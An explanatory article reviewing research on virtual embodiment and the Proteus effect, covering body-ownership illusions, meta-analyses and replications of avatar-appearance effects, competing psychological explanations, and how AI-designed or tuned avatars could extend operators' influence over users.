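# How AI-designed avatars can change the people who use them, and what limits should apply

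## What is virtual embodiment, and what changes when an AI designs it?

An avatar is a body or image that represents a user in a virtual setting and that the user controls, such as a character in an online game or the life-size body that someone wearing a virtual reality (VR) headset sees when they look down. Virtual embodiment means taking on such a body in place of one's own. Psychologists and computer scientists study it partly because people can come to feel that the virtual body belongs to them, and partly because, in a series of experiments beginning in 2007, users acted and thought in line with what their avatar's appearance suggested. Researchers call that tendency the Proteus effect.

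Until recently, a person made the avatar, usually the user, a games artist or an experimenter. AI systems can now generate an avatar for each user, choose among variants and change it later. This gives a new kind of influence to the operator, meaning the company, employer, clinic or other organization that runs the system and decides its purpose. It is hard to say how much influence, because nearly all the evidence comes from avatars that experimenters designed, and applying it to AI-designed avatars requires inference.

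Wolf (2024), in a doctoral thesis on how people perceive virtual humans, uses "avatar" only for a virtual figure that a particular user controls, and "embodied agent" for one run by an algorithm or a recorded animation. A scan of a person is that person's avatar if their own movements drive it, but an embodied agent that looks like them if software does. A digital double is a realistic copy of a particular person that may move or speak without that person's control.

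### What the feeling consists of

*The Sense of embodiment in virtual reality* (Kilteni, Groten and Slater, 2012) gave the field its working definition, which divides the sense of embodiment into body ownership (the feeling that the virtual body is one's own), agency (the feeling of controlling it) and self-location (the feeling of being inside it). In daily life these feelings occur together and go unnoticed, but a person can have one without the others. A gamer who watches a character from behind has plenty of agency but little self-location. *EEG biomarkers of the sense of embodiment* (Esteves and Vourvopoulos, 2026) mentions anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological condition in which patients experience one of their own limbs as acting independently of their will.

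Self-identification means recognising a representation as oneself, which is different from feeling ownership of a virtual body. *Am I Still Me?* (Fiedler, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes to it. One is self-similarity, where the face, build or clothes look like the user's. The other is self-attribution, where users project their own personality, values or emotions onto the figure and see them reflected in it. People recognise themselves in a photograph without feeling that they are inside it, and they can feel ownership of a virtual body that looks nothing like them. The difference matters for design because a system creates likeness mainly by copying the user's looks and creates a feeling of ownership mainly by tracking the user's movements.

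### How a headset produces it

The basic technique behind virtual embodiment is older than consumer VR. In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen published in 1998, a participant watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand. The strokes they see and feel are synchronized, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Expectation also plays a part. Esteves and Vourvopoulos describe ownership as needing the incoming signals to fit the brain's existing map of the body, so the object has to be anatomically plausible and in a plausible place. How expectation and sensory timing interact is still unclear.

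VR does the same thing with a whole body, usually with movement instead of brushes. Sensors in the headset, sometimes with cameras around the room, record the user's posture. Many times a second, software applies that posture to the virtual skeleton and draws the scene from the position of the avatar's eyes. When the user raises an arm, the virtual arm rises where the real one would be. Matched touch can also produce ownership, but matched movement adds agency, a difference that *Effects of virtual hands and feet on the onset time and duration* (2022) describes. The match does not have to be perfect. In the *Am I Still Me?* experiment, the picture lagged the movement by 126 milliseconds on average, and Fiedler and colleagues still measured differences in ownership between avatars.

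Users cannot see their own face in a first-person view, so designers often add a virtual mirror that shows the whole avatar copying every gesture. The mirror is important for questions about appearance because, without one, a user who has been given a new face may hardly see it.

### How strong the effect is, and which cues carry it

Researchers usually report the strength of such effects as one of two numbers, d or r. Take an invented example. One group of people exercises in athletic-looking avatars and averages 35 minutes; another exercises in ordinary ones and averages 30. Whether five minutes is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread within each group, is 10 minutes, then d is the gap divided by the spread:

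d = (35 − 30) / 10 = 0.5

The two groups still overlap heavily. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random member of the athletic group outlasts a random member of the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The other number, r, is a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the avatar and the minutes have no linear relation. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so this d of 0.5 equals an r of about 0.24. By a rough convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large; for r, the corresponding values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

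The broadest survey of ownership itself is *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Body Ownership Illusions* by Mottelson, Muresan and colleagues (2023), which covers 111 papers from 2010 to 2021. It found that embodying an avatar generally leads to modest ownership and slightly higher agency. It also found that many of the studies were too small to detect effects reliably, and that laboratories used different tasks, questionnaires and analyses. According to *Towards Embodied Identities*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Thompson, Lange-Nawka and Wünsche, the meta-analysis linked ownership most strongly to matching the avatar's movement to the user's, and also to consistent appearance, point of view, the avatar's degree of abstraction and matched touch.

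Individual experiments mostly find that matched movement strengthens the illusion of owning a virtual body. *Visual-Tactile and Visual-Motor Influences on Virtual Body Ownership* (2014) reports that, in a study of 60 people, matched movement did more than matched touch to produce the illusion. In *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (2025), comparing matched with unmatched movement gave r values of 0.44 to 0.70 for ownership and 0.79 to 0.81 for agency. These values are large, but they come from a test on ranked scores and can't be compared directly with the 0.24 above. Dewe, Sill and colleagues (2024), in *The role of visuomotor synchrony on virtual full‐body illusions*, found that matched movement raised ownership and agency in both adults and children aged five and six, and that the children felt more ownership than the adults.

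Maselli and Slater (2013) concluded from the three experiments in *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion* that a first-person view is necessary for people to feel that a whole virtual body is their own. Seeing a realistic body in the same place and posture as one's own could be enough, even without matched touch or head movement. Matching cues then strengthened the illusion and mismatched ones weakened it, while shifting the body 40 centimetres to the left was enough to prevent it. In a 2020 experiment, *Which Body Would You Like to Have?*, ownership was very high in first person and almost absent in third, although the first-person condition also included touches on the legs and hands. These findings don't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis. If nearly every VR study already uses a first-person view, viewpoint will explain little of the difference between studies,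 even if it is essential. The findings also suggest that users are unlikely to feel full ownership of avatars on a flat screen, which players often see from behind, though they may still identify with them.

Laboratories add mirrors to strengthen embodiment, but Thompson and colleagues report that Mottelson's team found lower ownership in studies with a mirror. One suggested reason is that the reflected face did not move when the user's did. Thompson and colleagues had 39 people, 36 of them men, hold a conversation in VR twice, once in a generic avatar with a still face and once in a personalised one that copied their expressions. Ownership was 8.8% higher with the personalised avatar, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two tests. Because the avatars differed in both likeness and facial movement, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

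"Realism" covers several features that have different effects. Maselli and Slater found that realistic skin and clothing could affect the strength of the illusion. Ogawa and Narumi (2026), in *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment*, found that the rendering style of virtual hands made no difference to ownership, whether or not it matched the surroundings. Likeness to the user seems to matter. In *Am I Still Me?*, photorealistic copies of the participants produced more ownership, self-location and self-identification than photorealistic strangers did. The copies still fell short of the participants' real bodies, but everyone did the real-world condition first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of that gap.

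The ranking of cues also depends on the device. Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a view of the real room, so users still see their own bodies. In *Self-Similarity Beats Motor Control in Augmented Reality Body Weight Perception*, Fiedler, Botsch and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 59 people who looked at a virtual human. It either copied their movements or moved by itself, and had either their own appearance or a generic one. Resemblance to the user clearly increased both embodiment and self-identification. Controlling its movements had less effect than in comparable VR studies.

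Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires about how much a body felt like the participant's own. Researchers have also asked people to point to a hidden limb after the illusion and measured sweating when something threatens the virtual body, but the results are inconsistent. Esteves and Vourvopoulos reviewed 35 studies of brain activity and found no signal reproducible enough to serve as a general marker of embodiment. In the experiment by Dewe and colleagues, questionnaire answers differed between matched and unmatched movement, but skin measurements did not. Girondini et al. (2025) reviewed work with indirect measures and found only a mild effect of matched movement on ownership, so part of the questionnaire result may reflect what participants think they ought to report. The same review found that changing a body's appearance did not affect indirect measures of agency. If that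 holds outside the laboratory, an operator could alter how a user looks without the user feeling any loss of control.

### Choosing, being assigned, or having a system decide

Outside laboratories, most people choose their avatar from a menu or make one with an editor. Thompson and colleagues note that the tools in social VR are often restrictive, or so laborious that some users would rather pay someone else to make their avatar. Choice also makes it harder to study how avatars affect people. If people in muscular avatars turn out to be more aggressive, the reason may be that aggressive people prefer muscular avatars.

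Experimenters get around this by assigning the avatar. In *Am I Still Me?* every participant wore a copy of themselves, a stranger of the same gender and a stranger of the opposite gender, in an order the researchers varied from person to person. Researchers can then attribute differences between those conditions to the avatar with some confidence. But assigning avatars cannot show what happens when users get a body they wanted.

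An AI system can also generate a user's avatar or tune it. Tuning means adjusting the avatar in response to the user's measured behaviour to move an objective, which is the measured outcome the system is set to raise or lower, such as purchases or minutes of exercise. This is closer to assigning an avatar than to letting the user choose one, though it may feel like choosing if the system offers four faces and the user taps one. A laboratory assigns bodies by a fixed plan, whereas a tuning system would give each person the body it predicts will move the objective for that person.

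Who sees the change also matters. In a shared virtual room, each headset draws its own picture, so people can see different versions of the same avatar. Software could show a woman a taller version of herself in her mirror while her colleagues see her at her usual height. Any effect must then come through how she sees herself. Or it could give her a warmer smile that only her colleagues see, which would affect her only through how they treat her. But the two channels do mix. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Latoschik and others in which the appearance of the other person's avatar changed users' sense of ownership of their own.

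### What AI adds

The first change is that AI reduces the equipment and work needed to make an avatar. The copies in *Am I Still Me?* required a ring of 97 cameras, and Wolf recounts that making virtual humans of any kind once took tedious manual work. Thompson and colleagues took one photograph of each participant with an ordinary phone, and commercial software turned it into a three-dimensional head that could copy the wearer's expressions. This took five to ten minutes per person, though it was not fully automatic and put everyone's head on the same stock body. The same paper reports that in 2026 many consumer headsets did not yet support advanced face or eye tracking, though newer ones were starting to.

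Once a body is stored as a set of numbers, software can change any of them. Wolf illustrates this with a photorealistic copy of a person, made heavier or lighter in steps of two points of body mass index using a statistical model of how real bodies change. Clinicians hope to use such avatars to treat distorted body image. The same control would let an operator produce a slightly slimmer, older or more confident-looking version of every user, at almost no extra cost per version.

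A commercial system could also keep adjusting an avatar over time. Experimenters choose an avatar before the session and keep it fixed, since changing it halfway would spoil the comparison, but a commercial system doesn't have that constraint. It could make a small change on Monday, record how the user behaves, and keep or discard the change by Tuesday. This is an inference from what the software can do. The embodiment experiments described above all kept the avatar's appearance fixed within each condition, so they don't measure how much repeated adjustment would add.

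## Does the look of an avatar change how its user behaves?

The ownership experiments measured how a virtual body feels to the person inside it. In 2007, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University published two experiments on a separate question, whether the body's appearance changes what that person does. They named the effect after Proteus, a Greek sea god who could change his shape.

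### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 32 students each put on a headset, received an avatar with either an attractive or an unattractive face, and looked at it in a virtual mirror for about a minute. Each student then met a stranger in the virtual room who was secretly working for the experimenters. On average, students given attractive avatars stopped 0.98 metres from the stranger, while those given unattractive avatars stopped 1.74 metres away. The attractive group also revealed more facts about themselves, an average of 7.19 compared with 5.42.

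The confederate could not see which face a student had, because the confederate's headset showed every student with a neutrally attractive face. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the confederate was friendlier to better-looking students and the students responded to that.

Yee and Bailenson gave the size of the distance effect as a d of .40, which would make it modest. That is almost certainly a labelling slip. Their t value, which is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error, was about 2.4, with 30 degrees of freedom (32 people minus two groups). The two standard conversions give:

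r = t / √(t² + df) = 2.4 / √(5.76 + 30) = 0.40

d = 2t / √df = 4.8 / √30 = 0.88

So the .40 is an r, and the d is about 0.88, a large effect. Later studies found roughly half as much, but someone who reads the .40 as a d will think they found about as much as the original did.

The second experiment, with 50 students, varied the height of the student's avatar. It was shorter than the confederate's, taller, or the same height, but the confederate always saw an avatar of equal height. The pair then played four rounds of a version of the ultimatum game, taking turns proposing how to split a hypothetical 100 dollars. If the other player rejected the split, neither got anything. The confederate's last offer was deliberately unfair, leaving the student only 25 dollars.

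Avatar height made no difference to the first split students proposed. In their second proposal, students with tall avatars kept $60.63 on average and those with short avatars kept $52.06. Of the students with short avatars, 72% accepted the unfair offer, compared with 31% of those with equal-height avatars and 38% of those with tall ones.

These percentages fit 13 people out of 18, 5 out of 16 and 6 out of 16, so a handful of students deciding differently would have changed the result. Students with tall avatars were no tougher than those with equal-height avatars. The difference came entirely from students with short avatars, who gave in more often. One of the three measures showed no effect. Height may take a round or two to have an effect, or chance may have contributed to the later results, and an experiment this small can't distinguish between those explanations.

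Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, investigated whether the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. They found that the height and attractiveness of players' characters in an online game predicted how well the players did. This is weak evidence for the Proteus effect, because no experimenter assigned the characters, and the keenest players may prefer tall, good-looking ones.

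In their other study, an experiment, participants spent about 15 minutes in VR with a confederate, using a taller or a shorter avatar, then took off the headset and negotiated face to face. Those who had used the taller avatar bargained more aggressively. If that result is right, an avatar's effect can continue after the user leaves VR, at least for a few minutes.

### What the studies add up to

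Researchers have since tried many other bodies. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) describes people who walked more slowly after using an elderly avatar, and others who did better on a cognitive task in a body resembling Albert Einstein's. In one experiment, engineers thought up uses for a new technology in public transport. Those whose avatars looked like inventors came up with more ideas centred on the technology, while those whose avatars looked like ordinary passengers thought more about passengers. Chang (2014) and Kaye and colleagues (2018) found no difference in behaviour between people using male and female avatars, though another experiment had found that people with female avatars scored lower on a mathematics test.

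A list like this is little guide to how strong or dependable the effect is, because you can find a dozen supporting studies for almost any theory. A better guide is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Ratan and colleagues published the first one on the Proteus effect in 2020. They found 83 candidate studies and kept the 46 that had assigned avatars at random. They took one result from each, choosing measures of behaviour over questionnaires where a study had both, and gave larger studies more weight. The average effect was r = .24. Studies that measured behaviour averaged .23 and those that measured only attitudes averaged .26, so the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

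An r of .24 converts to a d of about 0.49 (d = 2r / √(1 − r²)), almost the same as in the invented exercise example. A random person whose avatar is expected to raise a behaviour would again score higher on it than a random person in the comparison group about 64% of the time.

Ratan and colleagues claimed more than their figures support when they concluded that the effect is reliable and that nearly all the variation between studies is explained. The individual results ran from .02 to .76, with a variance of .019. Sampling error alone, the luck of who happens to take part, would produce a variance of about .010. That leaves .009, nearly half of the total, for real differences between studies, which is a standard deviation of about .095. If true effects spread around the average of .24 in a bell shape, 95% of them would lie between roughly .05 and .43. Some combinations of avatar and behaviour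 would then have almost no effect and others a substantial one, so the average is a poor forecast for any one of them.

### Small studies and missing failures

The average may also be too high, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often leave disappointing ones unpublished. This distorts small studies most, since a difference must be larger to be statistically significant in a small study. With two equal groups, the observed d must be at least 0.72 to pass the usual 5% threshold in a study of 32 people, and at least 0.43 in a study of 84, the average for these 46 experiments. If mainly significant results are published, the published small studies will exaggerate effects even when the researchers were honest and careful.

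In the literature on avatars, smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, with a correlation of −.56 between sample size and effect size. Ratan and colleagues wrote to the first authors from 28 studies to ask for unpublished work, but only ten replied, which added four papers.

They then estimated how much the missing studies might change the result. Trim-and-fill assumes that, without publication bias, small studies would scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect. Where studies with weaker results seem to be missing, it adds imaginary ones. Here it added 19 and lowered the average to .18, which is a d of about 0.37 and a 60% chance of outscoring a random person in the comparison group. In another calculation, adding ten unseen studies with no effect at all lowered the average to .20, and adding 31 lowered it to .15. Unpublished studies with disappointing results could therefore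 shrink the effect considerably, but it would take a great many to remove it.

Ratan and colleagues also offered an innocent explanation for the pattern. Experiments with headsets are expensive and slow, so they tend to be small, and headsets may produce stronger effects than screens. In that case, the small studies' results would be accurate for their own conditions, and the correction to .18 would be too large.

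*A new meta-analysis of the Proteus effect* (Beyea, Ratan and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. It pooled 56 experiments and found an average effect of .23, not significantly different from the earlier figure. Effects were stronger in studies that used VR than in those that used flat screens, but those studies also differed in their avatars, tasks and participants. If the VR studies were generally smaller, publication bias would have inflated their results more, creating an apparent advantage for VR even if it made no difference. Large headset experiments could distinguish a real effect of VR from publication bias, but averaging the small ones again can't.

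The two meta-analyses share an author and address the same question in largely the same field, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. Expert opinion also adds less than it seems to. Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025), in *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, include the influence of avatars on their users among the five. They drew up the list from their own experience, supported it with meta-analyses where they could, and checked it with 11 other VR scholars, dropping findings that some of them doubted. The list is good evidence of what the field believes, but it isn't an independent test, and Bailenson ran the 2007 experiments.

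Low statistical power makes all of this harder to read. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose the true d is 0.37 and a researcher divides 84 people into two groups of 42. The t value to expect is

t = d × √(n / 2) = 0.37 × √21 ≈ 1.70

where n is the number of people in each group. The result needs a t of about 1.99 to count as significant. Because the observed t will vary around 1.70 from one sample to the next, it clears that bar only about 40% of the time. A typical study would miss a real effect more often than it found it. For an experiment with 32 people, like the one on attractive faces, the chance is about 17%.

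The table compares the three estimates. The last column gives the total number of people a two-group experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| Estimate | r | d | Chance that a random person in one group outscores a random person in the other | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and Bailenson, distance from the stranger | .40 | 0.88 | 73% | about 44 |
| Ratan and colleagues, average | .24 | 0.49 | 64% | about 135 |
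| Ratan and colleagues, after trim-and-fill | .18 | 0.37 | 60% | about 230 |

The 46 experiments each had between 12 and 298 participants. A researcher who planned a study around the original result would have recruited far too few people to detect the corrected average. A single failure to find an effect, such as one of those with male and female avatars, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Ratan and colleagues suggested that the Proteus effect may be one of the stronger effects of digital media. They compared their average with correlations of .06 to .19 from earlier meta-analyses of video games and aggression. If corrected to .18, their average would fall inside that range, although the same correction might also shrink the video game correlations.

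### Attempts to repeat the findings

A replication, which repeats an earlier experiment with new people, avoids some of these problems, particularly if the researchers will publish whatever they find. Three teams have rerun well-known Proteus experiments online, partly to find out whether VR research works outside the laboratory. None copied the original procedure exactly.

Ma, Cackett and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Based VR Experiments Powered by the Crowd*, adapted the height experiment for headset owners who did small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, and had 59 usable participants. Each played the splitting game against two computer-controlled opponents, one male and one female, whom they believed to be other participants. Height had no significant effect on the splits people proposed or on whether they accepted unfair ones. People seem to have taken the game seriously,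 since they kept about 60% of the money on average and accepted 22% of unfair offers, much as in earlier studies.

It is doubtful that this experiment tested the Proteus effect. The software changed the opponent's size but not the participant's own body, so nobody saw themselves as tall or short. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain the result. They also suggest that the illusion may not have worked, that their participants were more varied than a group of college students, or that the original hypothesis may be wrong. With 59 people, a plain two-group comparison would detect an effect of d = 0.37 less than a third of the time, so the failure to find the effect doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

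In contrast, Huber and Gajos (2020) report in *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples* that their adaptation of the same experiment replicated the laboratory finding, and that the result held on desktop computers, mobile devices and headsets. They recruited unpaid volunteers by offering them feedback on their negotiating skills. Because this was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a changed procedure, it supports the general claim that perceived height affects bargaining more than it supports the particular numbers from 2007. The result across devices is also somewhat at odds with the stronger effects that Beyea and colleagues found in VR, though failing to find a difference between devices does not show that there is none.

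The largest of the three reruns repeated a different experiment, from 2013, in which Kilteni, Bergstrom and Slater had people play a djembe, a West African hand drum, in VR. Some had a light-skinned avatar in a suit and others a dark-skinned avatar in casual clothes. People with the casual, dark-skinned avatar moved more freely as they drummed. The experiment relies on a racial stereotype, and Martin Coesel and colleagues report criticism that researchers in this field use such stereotypes without considering the harm they do.

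*LUIDA* (Hu, Yokoi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the drumming experiment on Cluster, a commercial social VR platform, with people who used their own headsets at home. Participants first drummed for four minutes with a transparent body and plain grey hands, as a baseline. They then moved to a new virtual room, received one of the two avatars, warmed up in front of a mirror for 30 seconds and drummed for another four minutes. Of the 174 people who started, 16 left during the change of rooms, probably because they thought the study was over, leaving 158.

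The main measure is roughly the number of separate patterns of motion needed to account for a person's movements, so a higher number means more varied movement. In the casual, dark-skinned group it rose from 6.11 to 6.42, a statistically significant increase (p = .011, meaning an increase at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if there were no real change). In the formal, light-skinned group it rose from 6.19 to 6.36, which was not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues call this a partial replication.

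That description overstates the evidence. All participants had already practised for four minutes and then went from an almost invisible body to a visible one, so either group might have moved more the second time for reasons unrelated to the avatar's appearance. An increase that is significant in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A fair test of appearance compares the two avatars directly, and their scores of 6.42 and 6.36 were not significantly different (p = .475, r = .057).

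A simpler measure, the total distance that the head and hands moved, seems to support the Proteus effect slightly more. It rose by about 9% in the casual group and fell by about 2% in the formal one. The groups did not differ significantly at the end (p = .122, r = .123), but the casual group had started out moving slightly less than the formal group. Comparing the two groups' changes would therefore have been a more sensitive test, but Hu and colleagues did not do this.

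The result also does not show that the effect is absent. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the avatars runs from −.10 to .21 on the first measure and from −.03 to .27 on the second. Both ranges include zero and the corrected average of .18. Even with 158 people, a two-group comparison has only a little over a 60% chance of detecting an effect that small. The rerun also tracked only the head and hands, while the original experiment tracked several parts of the body, so the rerun could have missed looser movement elsewhere.

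### How far the findings carry

It is reasonable to conclude that an avatar's appearance can shift its user's behaviour, on average and within a single session. The experiments assigned avatars at random, so the effect can't be due to certain people choosing certain avatars, and the average effect stays above zero after correction for publication bias. The size of the effect is much less certain. A d between 0.3 and 0.5 is a fair guess for a typical experiment, but the replications are too few and follow the original experiments too loosely to confirm it, and effects evidently differ between kinds of avatar.

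Researchers know little about how long the effect lasts. Only five of the 46 experiments measured behaviour after people had stopped using the avatar, too few for Ratan and colleagues to compare with the rest. The face-to-face negotiation and the slower walking after using an elderly avatar both happened soon after the session. Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan (2025), in *The Proteus Effect*, still list the long-term psychological and social consequences of using avatars as a topic for future research. Someone who uses the same avatar for an hour every day might change more and more, or might stop noticing it after a week.

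The participants were also a narrow group. Their average age was just under 21 in the experiments that reported it, and about 61% of participants across the studies were male. Children and older adults may respond differently.

Experimenters also tend to compare opposites, such as attractive and unattractive avatars or tall and short ones, because a strong contrast is most likely to reveal an effect. An operator who flatters users would replace an ordinary avatar with an improved one, which is a smaller change. In the height experiment, that smaller change did not make people more likely to refuse a bad deal. However, the assigned avatars in most experiments meant little to their users, and an avatar that people customise themselves may influence them more. Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, found that athletic avatars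 lowered people's heart rate while they held weights only if they had customised the avatar. Avatars that an AI system personalises could have a larger or smaller effect than the published average. These experiments don't show which, because they used avatars designed by people.

Even a much smaller effect could matter to an operator with many users. Suppose 10% of users buy something in a virtual shop, and a change to their avatars raises everyone's inclination to buy by a tenth of a standard deviation, about a quarter of the corrected average. If that inclination follows a bell curve, the share who buy rises to nearly 12%, which is about 19,000 more buyers per million users. No user would notice the difference, and an experiment with 84 people would almost certainly not detect it.

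## Why would an avatar change its user, and when does it fail to?

Experiments on the Proteus effect give people different avatars and record how they behave. Researchers disagree about why an avatar would change behavior, and each explanation predicts the effect under different conditions. One explanation is that users see the avatar as themselves, so a body that never feels like theirs should have little effect. Another is that seeing a costume is enough, in which case it should hardly matter who is wearing it.

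### Judging oneself by one's looks

Yee and Bailenson explained their 2007 results with the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Bem argued that when inner signals are weak or ambiguous, as they often are, people infer their attitudes and feelings from what they do, much as an onlooker would. Martin Coesel and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which men looked at a picture of a woman while hearing a fake heartbeat. When the heartbeat was fast, the men believed they were more attracted to her.

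The process would start when a user sees a tall avatar in a virtual mirror and treats its body as their own. Because the user shares the common belief that tall people are confident, they infer, probably without noticing, that they are confident too, and so they bargain harder. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on users seeing the avatar as themselves, and it should be strongest where they have no settled view of themselves. A taller avatar should therefore influence a professional negotiator less than a student who has never haggled.

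Yee and Bailenson also thought that VR strengthens the effect through deindividuation, a state in which people lose sight of their personal standards and follow whatever norms the situation suggests. Crowds and anonymity can cause it. In 1979 Johnson and Downing dressed people either as nurses or in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group, and asked them to give someone electric shocks, which were fake. People in the robes chose stronger shocks than people in nurses' uniforms, and deindividuation made the "nurses" kinder. Deindividuation seems to make people act the way their costume suggests, whether that is kind or cruel.

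A headset might do the same by hiding the user's own body and putting another in its place. If so, reminding users who they are should weaken the effect. Martin Coesel and colleagues found no avatar experiment that had tested this.

### The costume as a cue

In *The Priming Effects of Avatars in Virtual Settings*, Peña, Hancock and Merola (2009) proposed a simpler explanation: priming, in which encountering one idea brings related ideas to mind more readily. When a user sees a Klan robe, it activates a stereotype of aggression, which makes aggressive thoughts more likely and friendly ones less likely. This explanation doesn't require users to draw any conclusion about themselves, so it predicts that an avatar can affect them on an ordinary screen, without any illusion of owning its body.

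In the first experiment, 51 students worked in groups of three, each steering a character on a desktop computer. The characters in each group all wore the same color cloak, either black or white. The groups discussed how to punish a player who kept attacking unarmed opponents. Afterwards, students with black cloaks rated their intention to make such attacks at 3.13 out of 7, compared with 1.57 for those with white cloaks. They also felt less attached to their group (4.84 compared with 5.61), although in a separate analysis that difference appeared only among the men.

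The intention scores are hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked what students would do if they played the game "using this character". A student could answer aggressively for the character without having become more aggressive. Each student also spent the discussion looking at two other people in the same cloak, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wearing the cloak from the effect of seeing it on others.

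The second experiment avoided both problems. Each student worked alone, using an avatar in a Klan robe, an avatar dressed as a doctor or a transparent avatar. The students walked through a virtual museum and wrote a story about each of two ambiguous pictures. Two judges who did not know which avatar each student had used rated the stories for aggression from 1 to 6. Among the 88 students in the analysis, those whose avatars wore Klan robes wrote more aggressive stories than those with transparent avatars, averaging 2.76 compared with 1.91. The effect size (d) is about 0.9 if the groups were of equal size, though small studies tend to exaggerate effects.

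The results on friendliness are compatible with self-perception theory, although Peña and colleagues thought they counted against it. They said the theory could explain new aggressive thoughts but not the suppression of friendly ones. But someone who infers "I am hostile" could easily go on to infer "I am not friendly", so the theory can accommodate suppression. The data also don't clearly show suppression. Students whose avatars wore Klan robes wrote stories with less warmth between characters than students with doctor avatars (1.93 compared with 2.83), but neither group differed significantly from students with transparent avatars, who averaged 2.31. The doctor's coat may have added warmth, the robe may have removed it, or both.

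The experimenter also remarked, as if by accident, that the avatar looked like a Klansman or a doctor. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the clothes from that of the remark.

### Wearing an avatar and watching one

Priming does not seem to be the whole explanation, since it should work about as well when people watch an attractive avatar as when they have one. Yee and Bailenson tested this in a later experiment, which Martin Coesel and colleagues describe. Some participants saw their avatar copy their movements in a virtual mirror, and others watched a recording of it moving. Everyone then chose possible dating partners from a set of photographs. Among those who used the mirror, people with attractive avatars chose more attractive partners than people with unattractive avatars did. Those who watched the recording showed no difference.

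This is the best evidence that the link between user and avatar matters. But a mirror that responds to every gesture may hold attention better than a recording, so the result doesn't establish that users draw conclusions about themselves from their avatar's looks.

Another problem with priming is that its best-known demonstrations have mostly failed to replicate. In these, words about old age made people walk slowly, or words about intelligence raised their test scores. In one attempt to repeat the walking study, people walked more slowly only when the experimenter timing them had been led to expect it. The experiment with elderly avatars did find slower walking, even though neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew what to expect. An avatar may therefore affect behavior more reliably than a list of words, perhaps because it represents the person using it.

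Ratan and Dawson combined the two accounts. They proposed that seeing the avatar activates the ideas associated with it, as priming suggests, and that controlling the avatar then links those ideas to the user's ideas about themselves. The combined schema, or organized set of ideas, would then guide behaviour. They predicted that the effect needs both an avatar with a clear meaning and a connection between that avatar and the self.

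Joint activation fits both the mirror experiment and the results with desktop avatars, since the students in the desktop studies steered their characters themselves. But the account defines the connection to the self so loosely that it can fit almost any result. Researchers can infer a connection whenever an avatar changes its user, and the lack of one whenever it doesn't. To test the account, they would have to measure the connection before measuring the behaviour.

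### The case against self-perception theory

Self-perception theory remains the most cited explanation for why avatars change their users, but Martin Coesel and colleagues reject it in their 2024 review. Bem's theory describes how people infer attitudes from their own behaviour and the circumstances around it. The review objects that an avatar's height isn't behaviour, and that in most experiments the avatar does nothing revealing before its user changes. The theory also requires inner signals to be weak, and nobody had checked whether they were weak in these experiments.

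They also argue that the theory is hard to disprove. It predicts that users will act as their avatar's looks suggest, which only restates the Proteus effect, and most rival theories predict the same.

One experiment came closer to testing the middle step. Buisine and Guegan gave people creative-looking or ordinary avatars for a brainstorming session. People with creative-looking avatars had more creative ideas and rated their avatars as more creative. But those ratings did not statistically account for any of the gain in creativity, as they should have if seeing the avatar as creative helped produce it. Martin Coesel and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because people might make the inference unconsciously, and a rating scale would miss it. That is fair, but being able to explain the result away like this also illustrates their complaint about testability.

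They propose instead that users are deindividuated, that feeling embodied in the avatar strengthens the effect, and that users want to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. On this account, a person in Einstein's body would try harder on a test because doing badly would clash with their appearance. This explanation has a similar problem, since by their own account nobody had tested either deindividuation or dissonance as a cause of the Proteus effect.

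If dissonance explains the effect, users should feel uncomfortable when they act out of character for their avatar, whereas self-perception requires no discomfort. An experiment could help tell the two theories apart by having people with tall avatars bargain timidly and measuring how uncomfortable they feel.

### When athletic bodies don't help

Much of the evidence on when the effect fails comes from exercise studies, where researchers can record heart rate and effort as well as opinions. In *The Absence of Athletic Avatars’ Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*, Kocur, Mayer and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat earlier findings that athletic avatars make exertion feel easier and lower the heart rate. Each of their 32 participants rode an exercise bike in front of a virtual mirror, for 20 minutes with an athletic avatar and 20 minutes with a non-athletic one. The resistance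 rose by 10 watts a minute to 140. Participants also imagined cycling down a street and pressed a button when they thought they had reached the finish.

The avatar made no significant difference to heart rate, perceived effort or imagined speed. The team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The effort ratings were 5.3 times as likely if the avatars all had the same effect than if their effects differed. For imagined speed, the figure was 3.7. This is moderate evidence of no effect, and stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one.

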